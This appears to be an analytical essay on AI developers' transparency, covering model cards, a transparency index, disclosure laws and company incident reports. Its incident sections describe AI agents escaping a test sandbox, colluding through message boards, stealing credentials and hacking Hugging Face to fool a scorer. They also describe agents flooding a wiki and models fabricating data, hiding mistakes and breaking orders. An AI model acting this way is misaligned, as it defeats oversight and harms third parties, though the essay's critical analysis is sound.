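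Guidelines often recommend that developers explain their trade-offs, such as accepting lower accuracy to make a model fairer. None of the ten cards included such an explanation. This may be partly because the original model card format doesn't include trade-offs. Of the three formats, only IBM's fact sheets do.

The cards recorded almost as little about traceability, meaning where a model came from and how it changed. None explained where, how and when the developer had obtained and processed the training data. Their records of changes gave only version numbers and dates, so a reader could learn when a model had changed, but not what had changed or why.

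The study covered only ten cards, and one researcher did most of the classification. None of the ten was a long system card from a leading laboratory, so the study is better evidence about short cards than about the long system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

Developers also stop reporting things they used to report. When Islam and Zaman compared pairs of older and newer releases, they found 28 cases where the newer one met a criterion that the older one had missed, and 38 cases of the reverse. Total scores can hide these losses. Ai2's Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17 out of 24, but Olmo 3 gained three points and lost three others, including the point for reporting the computing power used in the final training run. Meta named the sources of the first Llama model's training data and the share from each, but its later reports had no equivalent list.

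A lost point doesn't prove that a company hid anything. Islam and Zaman counted an older description only if the developer had said it still applied, so a company could lose a point without changing its methods or withdrawing a document. They suggest that with each release, developers state which earlier descriptions still hold. This would help even expert readers. Mowshowitz has reviewed so many system cards that he now concentrates on what is new, and a new section is much easier to notice than a missing one.

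Test results should be the easiest part of a card to check, but developers rarely give enough detail. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a setting or the form of the prompt. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. So when a card gives only the developer's score, another tester might well have got a different one.

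### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored large AI developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each sufficient disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 for 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored a record 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

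The test also changed between 2024 and 2025, so the results alone don't show that companies became much more secretive. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. Several indicators became stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with an incomplete description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

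The group of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists scores for four newcomers of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%. Companies that prepare their own reports can earn points by disclosing new information in them.

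Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. That change is stronger evidence than the fall in the average because it doesn't depend on how the researchers worded an indicator. The edition published in December 2025 appears to be the latest, and Islam and Zaman were still using its criteria in October 2026.

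Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish good test scores because they help sell a model, and withhold accounts of its risks because these could help someone sue. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

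None of the 100 indicators covers the alternatives a company rejected, so a company could score 100 without describing any difficult choice. The closest indicators concern the stages of a release and the level of risk the company would refuse to accept.

### What the law makes public

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to a passage of SB 53 reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and cases, California legislators acted because some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or good enough to protect the public. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose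 AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | What companies publish | What only officials receive | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
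| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Incident reports | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where needed to deal with serious risks | The full framework, the full report on each model, and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

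SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The strictest duties, including the safety framework, apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these companies release a new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card, so the law makes part of a voluntary custom mandatory. The report is due by the time they deploy the model, which should prevent some delays like Google's. But the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so companies may still argue about what counts as experimental.

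The law also addresses undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, the subject of *Silent Revision* (2026). If a large developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the stricter duties begin, so damage to a company's reputation would probably hurt it more than the fine.

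The EU code comes closest to requiring a development log. For each model, a company must report why it considers the risks acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and how it decided to go ahead. A good decision journal contains much the same information. But the full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most.

### High scores and good practice

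A company can improve its documents without improving its models. After Wan and colleagues sent out provisional scores, the companies clarified and added to their answers, and the average score rose by almost ten points, though the models were no safer than before. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that IBM answers questions, but it doesn't show that its models are safer than those of a company that scored half as much.

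Companies can also fill in a section while telling the reader almost nothing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developers tested the model or when its safeguards failed. The study also found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation, so users don't seem to reward developers for documenting their models more thoroughly.

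Many users may not find the documents helpful. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Among the builders, 53% said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of the users.

Still, a form can expose omissions that a company could hide in its own account of a release. Anyone can see that the heading for training data has been left blank, but nobody outside the company will know if its account leaves out an engineer's warning. Standard headings also let readers compare companies, and a specific answer gives a regulator something to prosecute if it is false.

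The risk that readers will mistake a complete form for good practice is therefore a better reason to change the headings than to abandon them. If every system card had to include the main alternative to releasing the model and the staff's most serious objection, the fictional company would have had to mention the retraining and the engineer's request, or lie about them. Some companies would no doubt give formulaic answers, as most of the online platforms in Brandes's sample did when they had to explain their decisions. The public could do little about that, but the AI Office could ask for the records behind an answer.

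## What AI companies' incident reports disclosed and omitted

In May 2025, OpenAI admitted in an incident report that it had released an update despite its testers' doubts. By then, users had complained and OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Companies seldom mention such decisions in system cards.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted screenshots of the model praising absurd business plans and congratulating someone for giving up their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The next day, it published a short post explaining that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model overly flattering.

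Anyone who read only that post could have concluded that the episode was a technical error. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer post, which disclosed that it had decided to release the update despite concerns from testers. The company had trained the update with an added reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before its release had reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that might have explained their unease. It relied on the test and trial results instead, and later said this was "the wrong call".

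The longer post is close to a design rationale, but OpenAI did not disclose how many testers had doubts or exactly what they wrote, so the public cannot tell whether any of them urged a delay.

Outsiders could confirm the flattery from conversations that users had saved, but little else. Once OpenAI had withdrawn the update, they could not test it or find out whether the thumbs-up reward had caused the problem. The best reason to believe the account is that OpenAI didn't need to give it. OpenAI had already given a fairly harmless explanation in its first post, and the second made the company look worse.

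OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics looked good. The public can hold OpenAI to that promise only if people hear about testers' doubts the next time they arise.

### Anthropic's postmortems

In August 2025, many of Anthropic's customers complained that its models had become worse, and some suspected the company of quietly cutting quality to save money. On 17 September, Anthropic published an engineering postmortem in which it attributed the problems to three overlapping bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour, after engineers changed how they distributed requests among the servers. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third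 could exclude the most likely next word from a model's options, and was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip.

Anthropic published a short program that reproduced the compiler bug, so an engineer who rented the same kind of Google chip could run it. This is a useful precedent for companies that keep their code private, because a few lines made one important claim testable. But outsiders couldn't check the 16% figure or Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand, which was the claim suspicious customers cared about most.

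The postmortem also covered errors of judgment. Anthropic's engineers had relied on tests that missed the problems customers were noticing. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not connect them with the change they had made to the servers that day.

Anthropic published another postmortem on 23 April 2026, after weeks of complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code. This time it traced the trouble to three deliberate changes:

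| Change | Anthropic's reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: reduced how much the model reasons by default | Some users waited so long that the tool seemed to have frozen | Users found the model less capable, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April |
| 26 March: cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | Users could resume those sessions faster | A bug kept clearing the reasoning at every later step, which made the model forgetful until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April |
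| 16 April: told the model to write less | The latest model was wordy | The model got worse at coding, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately chose speed over quality for its customers, and later called that the wrong tradeoff. Customers could see the setting and change it back, so they could judge the tradeoff for themselves. Anthropic also quoted the instruction from 16 April, so anyone with access to the model could add it to a request and measure the effect. Anthropic's routine tests had found no harm from the instruction, but a broader set run later showed a drop of about 3%.

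In all these cases, customers had noticed a problem and kept some evidence of it. OpenAI's most serious incident so far began in its own test environment, where no customer could see it.

### Three accounts of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an AI agent tries to break into a program through a particular weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, got online, collected logins that other people had accidentally exposed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry.

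Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR staff wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) compared the three in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and found OpenAI's notably less technical than Hugging Face's.

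| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A few pages shorter than OpenAI's | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Form of the evidence | Lines of code and evidence from its own systems | Prose, with a timeline at the end | Quotations, charts and estimates, drawn from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Events | The break-in, as its own systems recorded it | April to late July, inside and outside OpenAI | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
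| Model reasoning | Hugging Face had no access to it | Summaries, with almost nothing word for word | Up to 30 passages word for word, and others in paraphrase |
| Staff decisions | It could not see those made at OpenAI | A few, mostly without reasons | Outside the agreed scope |

Hugging Face's account is valuable partly because OpenAI did not control it. If OpenAI had misstated when the break-in happened or how far it went, it would have contradicted Hugging Face's records. The two companies' records were consistent. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

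The other two accounts differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions. METR concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that, within hours of making contact with one another, they had worked out how to produce the required answers. According to METR, the agents expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained the answers honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on.

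OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to deceive the scorer, but it did not present this as the reason for the attack. Developers have known for years that models can steal answers, but hundreds of agents breaking into a company to disguise their cheating is considerably more alarming. The public learned of this motive because outsiders had read the transcripts. OpenAI's account and the outsiders' account also seem to conflict over whether any agent managed to falsify the records of its own actions.

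METR could also show how readily the agents joined in. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized that the attack was outside their task. Someone with only a summary of the events might have assumed that the agents misunderstood their instructions.

OpenAI's report explains the causes better, because OpenAI had the training records. OpenAI found that during some of the training that produced the main model, agents had increasingly cheated and looked for ways around their restrictions, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. It also found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. These findings plausibly explain why the agents turned to cheating, but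 no outsider has checked that explanation, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training.

Forlini pointed out that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. METR reported some of those instructions, which clearly told the agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that they would fail the task if they did anything else. Including this would have done OpenAI little harm, because it makes the instructions look better than a reader might have feared.

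### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI disclosed that its staff had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date | What staff found | What they did, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there was forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
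| 5 July | After an outage, responders saw that someone had taken control of an internal service | They shut the service down and rebuilt it, and cyberattack tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led to ExploitGym | They stopped the tests and, the next day, linked them to Hugging Face |

The decision of 27 June seems the most important, because stopping the tests then might have prevented the attack two weeks later. OpenAI reported the decision in one sentence, without giving a reason. Perhaps the staff thought a test of hacking skills was bound to set off security alarms. That would be an understandable mistake, and if OpenAI had disclosed it, readers could ask whether the company's new procedures would prevent it. Without the reason, they can't tell whether the staff misread the evidence, lacked the authority to stop the run or didn't want to delay the research.

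OpenAI had explained such a decision in its longer post on GPT-4o. But in its report on a far more serious incident, it conceded only that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI also wrote that in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents were unaware of the message board and did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. But responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen one in May. The report does not make clear whether this information failed to reach those leaders or reached them but did not register.

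Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report quoted essentially no reasoning from either the models or the employees. He concluded that teams had seen the message board more than once and had decided not to halt work or tell their superiors. His conclusion goes further than OpenAI's text, at least for May, but OpenAI invited such guesses by leaving out what the teams were thinking.

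The omission also makes OpenAI's remedies harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert had already gone off on 27 June, and staff let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an experiment after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change seems more useful than faster alerts because it would have applied to the staff who made the decision in June.

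### Six days at OpenAI

METR could not fill these gaps because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation, its safeguards and its plans to fix them. OpenAI also chose the period METR would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agents had been using message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They interviewed nine of its researchers and got the transcripts, one of the things METR has said such investigators need. They could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was probably a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from checking whether the model would behave the same way again.

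The investigation was planned for two days but lasted six. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as writing that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller set. If the investigation had ended on schedule, METR might have published a different explanation of the attack, in good faith and based on genuine transcripts.

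The investigators also tested whether the fuller set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Other examiners could use this method because it needs only two records of the same events. OpenAI supplied both records in this case, but forging them so that they agreed would have taken a lot of work.

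Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. METR estimates that the free access it received for this was worth about $400,000. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second Sol agent asked to review the case suggested that the first may have been too harsh. METR said it could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it.

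OpenAI could also remove any information from the text that was not already public. The private version of METR's report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, citing its intellectual property. METR said the unmarked cuts were unimportant. It admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stood by its conclusions.

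That admission supports the concern that an examiner who depends on a company's goodwill may soften its criticism. METR deserves credit for making it, but the published version probably errs, if anything, slightly in OpenAI's favor. Jackson and Ford objected more generally that a company with much at stake had chosen both the investigators and what they saw, though they accept that OpenAI may have had good reasons for its limits. METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agreed that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies to volunteer for such investigations.

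### The German wiki

Nine days after OpenAI published its 37 pages, the public learned of another episode, which the company had not disclosed. In May and June 2026, AI agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a website for German software developers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed what happened and published their findings on 4 September. A moderator had deleted many of the posts, but the researchers rebuilt the missing pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". They seem to have been working on timed research tasks and using the wiki to pass one another answers. The researchers found about 1,000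 more posts on other sites.

The usernames and the source of the edits are weak evidence of who ran the agents, because anyone can choose a name on a wiki and many companies rent machines in Microsoft's cloud, where nearly all the edits came from. But on 21 June, someone on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki in the way a person would, and the agents stopped posting the next day. This suggests that somebody at OpenAI had found the posts by then, more than two months before the public heard about them.

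OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson replied that the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. This does not rebut the report, because a company can investigate an incident thoroughly without telling anyone about it.

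In its fuller answer, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as a research matter, like the similar misbehavior it had described in its research publications and system cards. It said the Hugging Face breach had gone through the usual process for security incidents because it had harmed another company's security. The Next Web accepts this distinction and notes that the European Union's reporting deadlines don't clearly cover agents' posts on a wiki. Still, a moderator had to spend part of June cleaning up after the agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI could have told the moderator that the agents were its own without deciding whether the episode counted as research or security.

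Readers of OpenAI's August report could not have known from it that it omitted the wiki. They learned about the wiki because a small website outside OpenAI's control had kept a record at the time, and four people read it. Outsiders can discover omissions this way only when agents leave traces in public. If the agents had exchanged their answers on a server inside OpenAI, the Nightingale Collective would have had no record from which to reconstruct what happened.

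### OpenAI's reporting framework

After confirming the wiki episode, OpenAI promised to set rules for disclosing such behavior. It published them on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions or safety goals. The framework covers new ways that models act without permission, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, so it could apply to an episode like the wiki one even if it harmed no one's security. OpenAI also said it would lean towards disclosure when it wasn't sure how much an incident mattered.

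Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, mostly for complex cases involving other organizations | Later; OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished |

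OpenAI can delay the details for legal or security reasons, or to give another organization time to fix a weakness.

The deadlines are short, and for the simpler cases they would be a great improvement on what happened with the wiki. But the wiki and Hugging Face's servers belonged to other people, so both episodes might well have ended up on the slowest track. The public is therefore likely to hear about misbehavior sooner if it stayed inside OpenAI than if it affected others. There are good reasons for some of this delay, but OpenAI could still have set a deadline for the first notice, because it can disclose that something happened without explaining how.

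The first six reports all concern unreleased models or training runs:

- A model from the Astra family added instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, some of them telling it to ignore its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model wrote instructions to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- An internal model that was looking for companies' earnings found an access key someone had exposed online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
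- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-sharing sites without asking the user, partly so that they could cite the uploads as sources.
- Models in separate training runs left one another requests and answers in an internal software store.
- Agents that were working together put a workbook on public sites to share it, although they had orders to use only local files.

Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that OpenAI put each case on a new public page. The cases are embarrassing, and outsiders would have had little chance of discovering most of them. In the third, the model used someone else's key and then invented earnings figures. Someone who saw its answer might have noticed that the figures were wrong, but would have needed the company's account to learn about the key.

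OpenAI wrote that it had observed all six kinds of behavior in the past six months, or since mid-March, but according to Fried and Sabin, the models uploaded files to public sites in October and January. One explanation is that OpenAI discovered the uploads months later, when it went back through old transcripts after the Hugging Face breach. If so, the deadlines matter less than they seem to, because people can't flag a case until they notice it.

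In its August timeline, OpenAI listed an event on 26 May as the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing a file to an outside platform. Three weeks after publishing the timeline, it disclosed uploads from October and January, and by then the wiki's history had shown a post on 24 May. OpenAI may have meant only events connected with Hugging Face, or may not have found the uploads by August. But anyone who relied on the timeline would have thought this behavior began months later than it did. A reader could discover the discrepancy only by comparing several documents, which is a good reason for companies to correct old incident reports, as Anthropic does with its system cards.

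Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that decisions about the future of AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". The framework does not yet meet that standard, because OpenAI decides which cases qualify, investigates them and writes the reports. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the process "remains internal and voluntary", though he thought it was a step in the right direction and might encourage other developers to do the same. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had hacked into three organizations during testing, but it is not obliged to adopt OpenAI's categories or deadlines.

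OpenAI agrees that there should be common rules. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard, and that it hoped to inform future regulation. The company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until those criteria exist, a company can follow the framework exactly and still withhold a case by deciding that it doesn't qualify.

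The framework does let employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them. That could help when a middle manager wants to avoid embarrassment. But if Reuters was right about the wiki, an employee who wanted to disclose it in August would have been appealing to the people who were keeping it quiet.

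## How hindsight and publicity change what people write down

When OpenAI reported on the Hugging Face breach, it already knew how the episode had ended and that readers would judge the company by its account. Knowing the outcome can distort what honest people remember, and expecting an audience can distort what they write down, even in notes they make at the time.

### Tidied accounts

Scientists often publish accounts of their work that bear little resemblance to how they did it. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Medawar (1964) argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of inventing facts. A typical paper lists the results as if the scientist had collected them with no expectations, and leaves the question of whether they mean anything to the discussion section. Medawar argued that scientists actually start with a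 guess and choose their experiments and observations in light of it, so he wanted papers to begin with the discussion.

A company uses much the same order when it presents its test results and then concludes that a model is safe enough to release. But its managers may have already promised the model to customers for 10 March and chosen only tests that would finish by then. Readers would then misunderstand how the company made its decision, even if every number were correct.

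In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), the software engineers Parnas and Clements defended this kind of tidying. They argued that nobody designs software fully rationally, but that engineers should write their documents as if they had. Customers rarely know exactly what they want. Engineers discover important details only while building, then have to backtrack. They also have pet ideas they want to try, and they reuse old code to save money. But someone maintaining the program wants to understand it and doesn't need to know how its designers arrived at it. Mathematicians do the same when they publish a polished proof in place of the tortuous one they found first.

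Parnas and Clements wanted engineers to rewrite a design document whenever a change made it out of date, as though the change had been part of the original design. This is good advice for a maintenance manual. But if the fictional company followed it after correcting its test script, the new document would describe a script that had always handled time-outs properly. That would help a new employee but mislead anyone who wanted to know how carefully the company had tested its model.

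In one exception that would help the public, they recorded every alternative they had rejected, with the reasons, because people would later wonder about them.

### Hindsight bias

Someone who sincerely wants to describe a decision as it happened may not be able to. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes some of the first experiments on it. In one, students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. According to GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, four groups were each told a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. A fifth group was told no ending. All five then gave the probability they would have assigned to each ending from the background alone.

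Hearing an ending made people think it had been more likely, whether or not it was the true one. It also changed which background facts they thought had mattered. The second effect is especially troublesome for a development log, because its author chooses which facts to include. An engineer at the fictional company might remember the 58 time-outs as a glaring warning after the complaints about German, but she might have forgotten them if nobody had complained.

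FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other experiments, so it is probably real, but it may not be large in every case.

A decision journal guards against hindsight bias because the writer has to record a forecast before the outcome is known. In the fictional entry, the writer was 80% sure that fewer than 20 users would report a harmful answer in the first month. If 50 did, he might sincerely remember by April that he had grave doubts, but the entry would show otherwise. It could also protect him from unfair criticism by showing which figures he relied on and what drawbacks he saw in the alternative.

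Readers can learn little about his judgment from one failed forecast, since someone who is 80% sure should be wrong one time in five. If he made 50 such forecasts, about 40 should come true, and if only 25 did, readers would know to discount his confidence. To work this out, they would need the whole series and something like a hash commitment to show that he hadn't changed it. A journal also covers only the questions its author thought to ask, and he made no forecast about German.

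### The missing antidepressant trials

Accurate documents can still mislead if someone publishes only the flattering ones. Outsiders can seldom measure this because they don't know what is missing, but medicine is an exception. Companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify their methods in advance and submit the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the articles published in journals.

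| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The published articles reported success in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials successful, including the unpublished ones, and 37 of the 51 published ones, or 73%. So about half of the distortion came from leaving trials out, and the other half from presenting 11 unsuccessful trials as successes. In those 11 trials, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the main measure chosen in advance, so the articles highlighted a different one. Nine of the articles omitted the original result.

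The antidepressants worked better than a placebo on average, but journal articles made the benefit look 32% larger than it was. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the drug companies had failed to submit the bad results or the journals had rejected them. A company that publishes its own development log would be solely responsible for any results left out.

A later study suggests that rules can reduce the problem. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer drugs. Articles accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the benefit by half as much. In the meantime, new policies had required researchers to register trials publicly and report the results. The study included only 15 negative trials and can't prove that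 the policies caused the improvement, but it makes sense that companies would hide fewer failures when outsiders have a list of their trials.

People outside an AI company usually don't have such a list, so readers of the fictional company's design rationale would not know to ask about the two test runs that crashed.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

People can also leave things out earlier, by never saying or writing them. Some of the best evidence on how publicity affects this comes from the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and the members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later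 extended the policy to new ones.

Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected an audience. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that he feared publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tested this by following the 19 people who were members at the time of the change, from four years before it to four years after. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used software that groups related words into topics to measure how many subjects each member covered and how closely these matched everyone else's. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members gave views on the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second,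 Greenspan proposed a policy and members had to respond.

In the policy discussion, members used about 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They seem to have read out longer speeches and argued less. But the Fed had also begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which might have removed some short interruptions, and the economy had changed too.

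To get around this, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Editing and economic news should affect both groups, but newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. The table gives the additional change for a member with 20 fewer years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average for all members before the change.

| | Prepared views on the economy | Response to Greenspan's proposal |
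|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −52% |
| Topics | Less like their colleagues' | Narrower, and by one measure more like their colleagues' |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Publicity apparently made the newer members prepare more and then challenge the chairman less. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which effect mattered more by measuring how well each member's topics predicted what the others, especially Greenspan, talked about later. The newer members gained influence by this measure, so the researchers concluded that better preparation probably helped at least as much as conformity hurt.

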